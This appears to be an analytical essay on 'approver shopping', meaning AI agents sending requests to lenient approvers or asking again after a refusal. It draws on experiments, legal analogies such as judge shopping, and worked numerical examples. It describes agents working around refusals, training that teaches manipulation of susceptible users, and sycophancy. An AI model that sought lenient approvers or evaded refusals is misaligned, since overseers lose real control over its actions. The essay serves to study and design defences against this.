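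Organisations could measure approvers' leniency from their own records, but simple rejection rates would be misleading. If agents take their doubtful requests to lenient approvers, strict approvers will see mostly good requests and reject few. *Agent Reliability Profiles* also describes planting incorrect proposals among the real ones and blocking them before they take effect. Giving every approver the same planted proposals would allow a fairer comparison.

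### What agents do after a refusal

Agents seem to obey a direct refusal reliably, at least in simple settings. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models (GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5) in 100 simulated customer service situations at a retailer, in which an agent proposed actions such as cancelling an order. They ran each situation twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a refusal, and checked the outcomes in the retailer's records instead of relying on the agent's account.

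None of the 300 refused actions went ahead, and the agents completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. The agents also respected all 72 refusals that Deng and colleagues tested under pressure. In some of these, the customer's order was urgent, and in others the conversation still contained an earlier, broader permission that no longer applied. Each model had no failures in 100 cases, but its true failure rate in situations like these could still be as high as 3.7 percent.

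The software around a model was less reliable. Deng and colleagues tested 59 publicly shared workflows built with n8n, a tool for linking applications into automated sequences. Four carried out the protected action after a person had clicked "Reject". Three never checked the person's answer, and the fourth recorded the refusal as an approval. In a test of another framework, Agno, a user approved a bank transfer, then withdrew that approval and approved a different transfer. The software made the first transfer before it processed the change. When a refusal has no effect, an agent doesn't need to look for a more lenient approver.

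Deng and colleagues did not give the agents a second person to ask. They also checked only whether an agent took the forbidden action after a refusal, so one that asked again would still have passed. In several of the seven unfinished cases, the model did ask again, but for permission it already had. The results therefore show that these models rarely, if ever, ignore a refusal, but not whether they would then ask somebody else.

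Salerno and colleagues report one case in which refusals worked less well. An interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while the agent stopped asking but carried on, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent may also continue after a refusal by finding an acceptable alternative, and the interviewee couldn't tell which had happened.

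Denying a single action is different from ruling out an entire approach, but most approval screens have one button for both. A user who stops an agent from opening a password file may want only that file left alone, or may want the agent to avoid anything that requires the password.

This ambiguity matters even if refusals are binding, because an agent can easily change a request, for example by splitting a payment in two or copying a file under another name. If the refusal covers only the exact action, the agent can take each variation to a different approver as a new request. If it covers the whole approach, someone has to decide whether a new request is the old one in another form.

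### Agents that answer to several people

An agent with several approvers also has to keep track of who has authority over what. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 26 models serve several principals, the people an agent acts for. In one test, simulated colleagues with different levels of authority gave instructions that sometimes conflicted. For example, a chief executive might order a team to stop developing a model while an engineer asked to continue. The tested model had to choose which instructions to follow. Its score out of 100 fell if it accepted an instruction it should have refused or refused one it should have accepted.

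Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 96.9. Others did much worse, including GPT-5.4 at 74.4. Models also carried out the instructions less accurately when colleagues disagreed, with GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy falling from 94.2 percent to 86.8 percent.

The best models can therefore usually tell whose instruction should prevail when one person outranks another. But in approver shopping, the approvers usually have equal rank, so rank can't determine whose decision should prevail. The models also received all the instructions at once, so they never had to decide whom to ask.

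Another test came closer to that decision. The agent had to schedule a meeting that suited everyone required to attend, which meant asking people who had not yet given their availability. GLM-5.3 did best, succeeding in 80.1 percent of cases. Llama 3 70B, an older model, often settled on a time before asking everyone, and in one example it declared a consensus although a participant had said the time was impossible. This shows that agents can leave out people they ought to consult, but not that they prefer the people most likely to agree.

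Keeping track of authority becomes harder when it has more levels. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 853 tasks in which conflicting instructions had numbered ranks, with up to 12 per task. In a coding task, for instance, one instruction might require tabs for indentation while a higher-ranked one might require two spaces. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most tasks, 42.7 percent, followed by GPT-5.4 with 39.4 percent.

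These scores understate how well the models judge authority. A model passed a task only if it followed every instruction that should have prevailed, and the coding tasks had an average of six such instructions. A model with an independent 87 percent chance of following each of six instructions would pass only 43 percent of tasks. The models also date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

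In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of rank more clearly by keeping the number of instructions constant while increasing the number of ranks and conflicts. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points between the easiest and hardest versions, depending on the model. In another experiment, they changed the numbers that marked each rank without changing the order. This switched the result between pass and fail in 4 to 17 percent of coding tasks, although some of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

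An agent in an organisation with many levels of sign-off could therefore accept approval from the wrong person by mistake, and the log might look the same as if it had shopped for an approver.

### Whether training could teach an agent whom to ask

Developers often train models by rewarding them for results, such as a completed task or a satisfied user. This could teach an agent to choose lenient approvers, even if nobody intended it, because the agent would succeed more often by asking them. The advantage would be small if most requests were sound, since all the approvers would treat those alike. In the earlier example of ten approvers, the lenient one passes 55 percent of bad requests instead of 5 percent. If one request in 20 were bad, asking that approver would raise the agent's overall success rate by only 2.5 percentage points.

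One experiment suggests that a model can learn from even a rare pattern in its training feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn good ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easily influenced and would reward manipulation. Even when these made up only 2 percent of users, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Adding safety training or filtering out bad responses helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

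The experiment shows that training can teach a model to treat people differently depending on how easily they are influenced. The models did not choose their users, so the experiment does not demonstrate approver shopping. The models were also small by current standards, and the vulnerable users were simulations written to be that way.

A problem with a real product the next year supports part of this result. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The episode suggests that training on user feedback can make a widely used model flatter users too much, but the flattery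 did not target particular users. No later experiment seems to have trained a model to get approvals from people it chose and then checked whom it asked.

An agent could also learn who is lenient without any more training of the model. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a system that uses developers' past decisions to learn when a coding agent should ask for more input. A similar system with several approvers would collect a record of how each had responded. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than what the person wants. A system that treated every approval as a true preference might learn to send requests to the most tired approver.

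### When the approver is a model

Some operators use a second model to review an agent's actions, as Yan did for one group. The reviewer saw the user's task and a neutral description of each action, and could either allow the action or refer it to a person. It referred all seven overreaching actions, and the participants then approved 46 percent of them. The model was stricter than the people here, although it made only one fixed decision on each action.

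Some AI models are more lenient judges than others. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 10 models mark 600 answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect. They gave each model the right answers and tried several versions of the instructions and settings. The models marked answers accurately 96.5 percent of the time on average, but they differed in leniency, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff define as the share of a judge's mistakes where it passed a wrong answer. Leniency varied by up to 56.1 percentage points between models, and detailed instructions reduced it by 28.9 points.

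These gaps are smaller than they sound because the judges made few mistakes. A judge with average accuracy makes about 21 mistakes in 600 answers, so a difference of 56 points in leniency means about 12 extra wrong answers passed. The differences could be larger for an approver of actions, which usually has no right answer to check against. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the choice of model and instructions mattered more for ambiguous answers.

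The study could also have missed mistakes that the models share, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff counted the majority's verdict as correct when at least 90 percent of the judges agreed about an answer. Their figures show that an agent could gain by choosing among AI approvers, but they do not show how much protection several AI approvers would give if all of them had to agree.

AI approvers may also give in to repeated requests. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, a model guarded confidential information, such as a salary database, while unauthorised users tried to get it, sometimes by falsely claiming permission. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting the information fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 overall, but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. If a model weakens over time, an applicant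 could succeed by asking it repeatedly instead of finding a second approver.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should treat approvals relayed by other AI agents. If an agent passes on an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself. Agents cannot expand their authority to approve by delegating to one another. Claude should also check important approvals against other information, especially approvals of harmful or irreversible actions.

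OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, are broader on this point. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI tells its models to treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information with no authority of its own. By that reasoning, a forwarded email saying a manager has agreed would be evidence of an approval, and the model would still have to judge whether to believe it.

OpenAI resolves conflicts between principals mainly by rank. Zhang and colleagues list the Model Spec's five levels of authority as root, system, developer, user and guideline. A higher level overrides a lower one, and within a level a later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one. This works when one person changes her mind, but applied literally to two managers at the same level, it would let the second manager's yes replace the first one's no, which is what an approver shopper wants. OpenAI also tells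 its models to consider the intention behind instructions, and a model that did so might conclude that the first manager's refusal should still count.

Claude's constitution lets an operator give different users authority over different matters, such as design and budgets. An agent following this rule could not take a refused budget request to the head of design. When an operator's own instructions conflict, Claude should also generally follow the more cautious one. Applied to approvers, this principle would favour the refusal, but Anthropic wrote it for operators' instructions, not for two people who disagree about a request.

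Neither document seems to contain a rule on whether a model may ask a second authorised person after the first has refused. The closest passage in the constitution concerns obstacles in long tasks, including denied permissions. Anthropic warns Claude there against reasoning its way to concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply, and says that Claude may simply report that it can't complete the task. That would discourage Claude from looking for a second approver to get around the first. It would help less when the operator has said that either person's approval is enough, because Claude could then ask the second person without breaking any stated rule. Neither document seems to address an agent that goes to the lenient approver first and so has no refusal to get around.

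## Which lessons carry over to AI agents

Without a direct test, the reason to expect agents to shop is an analogy with issuers, banks and research sponsors. In the analogous case, several people can each approve an agent's request, and some are more lenient than others. The agent chooses whom to ask, its developer rewards it for finishing tasks, and approvers don't learn of earlier refusals. That agent should get more unsafe requests approved than it would if its approvers were assigned at random.

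### Which premises hold by design

The operator decides whether several people can each approve a request, whether the agent chooses which of them to ask, and whether one person's refusal carries over to the others. Many agents don't have several possible approvers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems that pause for a human decision, and the person they ask is generally the user. An agent has nobody else to ask if its only user is also the only person authorised to approve, so the analogy applies mainly to agents that work for organisations.

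Designers have already imagined such agents choosing approvers. *FABRIC* (2025) includes an example scenario in which an agent watches approval requests across several departments and sends each to the best-placed approver, given workload and urgency. In one variation, the agent responds to a rejection by re-routing the request to another approver or asking for clarification. Re-routing it is asking approvers in turn, though the scenario presents this as ordinary office procedure. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) proposes instead that a rejection should end the action by default, but lets each organisation configure this differently.

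The developer also decides what to reward. Whether that reward leads an agent to seek out lenient people, and whether people differ in leniency, are empirical questions. We have good evidence that bank examiners differ, but only indirect evidence that people who approve agents' requests do. Agents seem to obey refusals. In *DelegationBench* (2026), no model took the denied action in 268 valid trials. Like the results of Deng and colleagues, this doesn't show whether an agent would then ask somebody else.

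### An example with four approvers

Suppose four managers can each approve an agent's requests. They approve 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent of unsafe requests, and 80, 88, 94 and 98 percent of sound ones. These figures are invented, but they follow a pattern seen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where the screens that led people to approve more unsafe requests also led them to approve more legitimate ones. The last two columns of the table assume that 50 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and that the managers' mistakes are independent.

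| How the agent gets approval | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Unsafe approvals per 1,000 requests | Sound requests refused per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One manager at random, whose refusal is binding | 18.75% | 90% | 9 | 95 |
| The most lenient manager | 40% | 98% | 20 | 19 |
| Each manager in turn until one agrees | 59% | nearly 100% | 29 | 0 |
| Two managers at random, who must both agree | 2.9% | 81% | 1 | 182 |

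With random assignment, the rates are the averages for the four managers. With asking in turn, an unsafe request fails only if all four managers refuse it, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60, or 41 percent. The last row is an average over the six possible pairs.

The best arrangement depends on how much worse it is to approve an unsafe request than to refuse a sound one. If it is less than twice as bad, asking managers in turn does the least harm. If it is two to seven times as bad, it is best to use the most lenient manager. Random assignment is best between about seven and eleven times, and above that it is best to require approval from two managers. Approver shopping may therefore do no harm when an agent books meeting rooms, but it could do a lot of harm when the agent pays suppliers or deletes customer records.

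Two of the four rows depend on the managers making independent mistakes. If their mistakes overlap completely, so that each manager approves every unsafe request that a stricter one would approve, asking them in turn gets 40 percent of unsafe requests approved, the same as going straight to the most lenient manager. Two managers who must agree let through 9.2 percent instead of 2.9 percent. The other two rows stay the same because only one person decides in each.

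Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula for this loss of independence. A group of n reviewers whose mistakes have a correlation of ρ is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, four reviewers are worth 1.6, and no number of them is worth more than two. The paper is mainly about AI auditors built on the same model, but reviewers with nothing in common can also miss the same difficult cases. It cites an experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than expected by chance. Managers would probably also make some of the same mistakes.

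### How an agent could select for leniency without intending to

An agent that always asked the most lenient of the four managers would get 95 percent of its requests approved, compared with 86 percent under random assignment. Nearly nine-tenths of that gain comes from sound requests that a stricter manager would have refused by mistake. A developer who rewarded the agent for finishing tasks could therefore train it to prefer the lenient manager, mostly because she rarely refuses sound requests. As a side effect, she would also approve more unsafe requests, even if neither the developer nor the agent was aiming for that.

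The gain here is larger than the 2.5 points in the earlier example, where all ten approvers treated sound requests alike. It would also be easy to notice, because after 100 requests to each manager, the strictest would have approved about 76 and the most lenient about 95. An agent could learn which manager to ask without ever identifying an unsafe request.

Rewarding speed could have the same effect, if people answer faster by reading less. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the screen that produced the fastest decisions also produced the most unsafe approvals. In a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a related feedback loop, which they present as possible but not yet measured. Tired overseers approve plans quickly, and if developers treat those approvals as success, training may teach the system to write confident summaries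 that are easy to skim. They add that developers could create this loop without aiming for tired overseers, by measuring approval instead of well-checked action.

An operator who searches the agent's reasoning for a plan to evade scrutiny could miss this kind of selection, because the agent might note only that one manager usually answers first. Comparing the managers' decisions would be more informative.

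### What makes shopping easier for an agent

An agent can send a request to four managers in a few seconds. Issuers, by contrast, pay for the ratings they publish, and a bank that changes its charter has to apply and then adapt to a new supervisor. An agent can also keep a record of every answer each manager has given, and an operator running many copies of the agent could let them all use that record. An issuer or a drug company has to rely on reputation and its own more limited experience.

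Placing a greater burden on requests would discourage an agent from asking repeatedly, but it could also discourage it from asking at all. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that decides at each step whether to act alone or consult a single human, who decides at the same time whether to oversee it. One of the paper's main results assumes that asking is a burden for the agent. If the agent acts alone, the human in the model cannot override it, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask. A designer who adapted the model to several humans could keep the burden of the first request low and penalise only further requests after a refusal.

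### What makes shopping easier to prevent

The software that carries an agent's requests can log every request, including those that fail. Researchers studying credit ratings had no such record. Complete logging is harder when several agents share the work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that an operator must match separate logs across agents, clocks and organisations to establish who authorised an action and why.

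A log can also be authentic but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page, although nobody had tampered with those records. An approval log won't include a refusal that a manager gives by phone unless somebody enters it.

Operators can also remove the agent's choice of approver by changing the software, whereas the US Senate's plan to assign rating agencies needed a new law. *ContextNest* (2026), for example, describes a governed mode in which whoever writes a document cannot also approve it for use by AI systems. The designers enforce this rule in the API that programs use to change a document's status, not just in the user interface, so a misbehaving program can't bypass it. An operator could similarly give the agent a tool for requesting approval that accepts the details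 of an action but not the name of an approver.

### Shopping without fees

Managers don't usually earn a fee from an agent whose requests they approve, so they have less reason to cater to it than a rating agency has to cater to an issuer. But shopping can happen without a fee, as it has with search warrants. In the United States, police generally need a judge's approval to search a home, and they don't pay the judge. A study of warrant records from the first half of 1980, which also drew on interviews and observation, found that judges seldom rejected applications and that applicants practised "judge shopping", according to a summary by the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs.

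A 2024 ruling reproduced on FindLaw describes a case in which a federal magistrate judge refused, on March 14, to give the government a warrant to search a suspect's phone. Officers recovered the phone when they arrested her the next day, took it to Washington, and within a week submitted a substantially similar application to a judge there. The second judge wrote that it was hard to interpret this as anything but judge-shopping, and pointed out that the government could have asked the first judge to reconsider.

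Unpaid approvers can also be lenient because they are in a hurry. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), the largest quantitative study of warrants so far, analysed more than 33,000 warrant reviews. KSL NewsRadio reports that judges took an average of three minutes to sign off. Given the length and complexity of some warrants, the researchers concluded that judges often had not read them fully or carefully.

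A lenient manager could become more lenient if she is rushed. If four managers share 100 requests a week equally, each reviews 25. If the agent sends all 100 to the most lenient one, she has a quarter of the time for each and may start approving them without reading them. As with catering, her standard would fall as her share of requests grew, although she wouldn't be trying to attract requests. Managers may also have a stake in the agent's success, for example if their own targets depend on its output. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its work.

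### Routing requests

If software assigns each request to a manager at random, the agent cannot choose a lenient one. In the four-manager example, this cuts unsafe approvals from 40 to 18.75 percent. The strongest institutional evidence comes from the Gujarat trial, although its designers also changed the auditors' pay and checked their work. Chicago's courts offer a closer parallel because they began assigning warrant applications to judges at random. Techdirt's *Despite Not Finding Drugs Nearly 95 Percent Of The Time* (2020) reports that this partly stopped police from going to the most compliant judges, but gives no figures.

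Random assignment doesn't make anyone stricter. A quarter of unsafe requests still go to the manager who approves 40 percent of the ones she gets, so the operator may need to retrain or replace her. Random assignment can also send a request to somebody who is on holiday or knows nothing about the subject. If a manager doesn't reply, the software has to pass the request on, and the software, not the agent, should choose the replacement. Otherwise the agent could send requests while a strict manager is asleep and then pick a more lenient one.

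### Recording and disclosing refusals

An agent could still resubmit a refused request to reach a different manager. Making each refusal binding on every manager prevents this. The closest legal model is the American court that authorises surveillance of suspected foreign agents. Under the statute published by GovInfo, the court has 11 judges, and none of them may individually hear an application that another has denied. The judge who denies it must immediately write down each reason, and the government can then appeal to a separate three-judge court of review. The court denies so few applications that there is little evidence of how well the rule works.

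To enforce such a rule, the operator needs a record of refusals that every approval tool checks and the agent cannot edit. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a design guide to the software around a model, similarly recommends that the software save standing permissions only where the model can't write. But if a refusal is binding, one manager's mistake stops a sound request everywhere. In the example, 95 of the 950 sound requests would fail, compared with almost none if the agent could keep asking.

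Disclosure is a milder alternative that lets another manager decide but requires the agent to report the earlier refusal. Article 53 of the EU's medical device rules and American wiretap law both take this approach. According to Justia's *United States v. Martorella* (1978), anyone applying for a wiretap must describe all known earlier applications involving the same people, facilities or places, and say what the judges decided.

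Two other wiretap cases show how disclosure by the applicant can fail. In *United States v. Sullivan* (1984), the government argued that it hadn't broken the rule because the prosecutor who applied had made inquiries but didn't know about an earlier application. In *United States v. Bellosi* (1974), the government knew about an earlier application and decided for itself that the judge didn't need to hear about it. Similarly, one copy of an agent may not know what another has already asked, or an agent may leave a refusal out of its summary because it seems irrelevant. The software should therefore attach earlier refusals and the reasons for them to new requests automatically.

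The second manager may then copy the first one's judgement, which was the FDA's worry about "defensive" rejections. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having overseers record their own view before seeing an agent's recommendation. An operator could apply this to refusals by asking the second manager for a provisional decision before showing her the first one's reasons. This would take longer, and she might be reluctant to change her mind.

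### Appeals and reasons

Binding refusals need an appeal route so that sound requests refused by mistake can still be approved. Suppose each refusal in the four-manager example goes to a careful senior manager who approves 5 percent of unsafe requests and 90 percent of sound ones, with mistakes independent of the first manager's. Overall, 22.8 percent of unsafe requests and 99 percent of sound ones would then be approved. Both rates are better than when the agent can choose the most lenient manager. The main drawback is that the senior manager would have to review about 136 of every 1,000 requests. She may also fail to recognise the same sound requests as the first manager did, and appeals would then correct fewer mistaken refusals.

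An agent that automatically appealed every refusal would be using the senior manager as a second approver to try. The operator could let the agent propose an appeal but leave the decision to the person who assigned the task. That person may also want the task finished, but would have to put their name to the appeal.

How much power to give the senior manager is a separate problem. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) had two small AI models review proposals. When they could replace any proposal, each model spoiled 85 of 96 correct ones in a policy task. Ali then let them replace a proposal only if they gave a checkable record showing that the proposal broke a binding rule and the replacement didn't. They spoiled none, but could no longer improve proposals that followed the rule but weren't the best available. In a second task, the share of such cases that ended with the best choice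 fell by 51 percentage points for one model and 87.5 for the other under this restriction. By analogy, an operator could require a senior manager to identify a specific error before reversing a refusal. That would protect good refusals but also leave in place some that were merely overcautious.

The surveillance court's duty to give reasons may be useful for agents too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns that a bare "denied" can lead an agent to retry or look for a workaround, and recommends telling the agent who refused the action and that it did not happen. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), an automatic checker blocked actions that broke its rules. One small model, Qwen3.5-2B, tried each blocked action about 1.9 times when the checker gave no reason and 1.4 times when it did. Across all the models, agents met the missing requirement and completed 9.1 percent of denied actions when given reasons,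 compared with 5.5 percent without them. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports a larger benefit in 70 cases involving attacks on one model. After a denial, the agent completed the user's task 50 percent of the time with detailed reasons and 32.5 percent with a generic message. No attack succeeded in either case.

Both experiments used automatic rules, which can include a reason with each refusal without extra work, while a human manager has to write the explanation. An agent could also learn from detailed reasons how to word an unsafe request so that it passes, and neither experiment tested whether a second approver would then accept the reworded request.

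### When a revised request counts as new

A binding refusal also needs a rule for deciding when a request the agent has changed still counts as the same request. The surveillance statute bars a second judge from hearing the "same application", while the phone-search ruling treated a substantially similar application as judge-shopping.

A refusal should apply more broadly than an approval. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends that permission to run a command outside the agent's restricted environment cover only that exact command, so that changing a single character triggers a new request. This is sensible for approvals, because a small change can make a command dangerous. But if a refusal covered only the exact command, the agent could evade it with a trivial change, so a refusal should cover every version that would have substantially the same effect.

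The simplest way to decide whether two versions have the same effect is to send any revised request back to the manager who refused the original, as the government could have done in the phone-search case. That manager knows the objection and can see whether the agent has dealt with it. If the manager is away or unreasonable, the request can go to the appeal manager with its history. This makes extra work for managers who refuse often, and some of them may start approving requests to avoid seeing them again.

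A rule that is too broad would also hold up ordinary work. An agent may need a dozen steps to carry out one decision, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests that a new step doesn't need a new approval if it stays within what the user approved. If the agent needs wider access, it should ask for that separately. Similarly, after a refusal, a plan counts as a new request if it drops the access the manager objected to, but not if it reaches the same data by another route.

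### When an agent should choose

Random assignment wastes expertise. A security engineer may catch a dangerous firewall change that an accountant would approve, or approve a sound one that the accountant would refuse out of caution. Letting agents choose can also help when, as in the FABRIC scenario, the usual approver has too much work and a qualified colleague is free. If an urgent repair waits overnight for a randomly chosen manager, the delay could do more harm than the occasional mistaken approval.

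An AI model that does a task well may still be poor at reviewing others' work on it. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, compared two models that had each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own. When each reviewed a third model's answers, 786 of which were correct, one finished with 813 correct answers and the other with 762, fewer than it started with. Human experts may differ less, but the result suggests choosing reviewers by how well they review rather than how well they do the underlying task. An operator could measure reviewing skill with planted requests.

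A reasonable compromise is for the agent to state what expertise a request needs and how urgent it is, and for the software to pick at random among the qualified people available. The agent could still exaggerate the urgency, or describe a payment as a technical matter to reach a more lenient group. Small organisations may have only one qualified person for each subject, which makes random selection impossible, but then an agent that can't change the request's subject can't choose its approver either.

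If an operator does let the agent choose, it can assign a small share of requests at random and compare approval rates. In the four-manager example, 95 percent of requests would be approved when the agent chose the manager and 86 percent when the manager was chosen at random. About 150 randomly assigned requests would usually be enough to detect that gap. The gap alone would not prove that the agent was selecting for leniency, because well-matched experts also approve more sound requests. The operator could distinguish the two explanations by planting unsafe requests, since a good expert should refuse more of them than the average manager does, and a lenient manager should refuse fewer.
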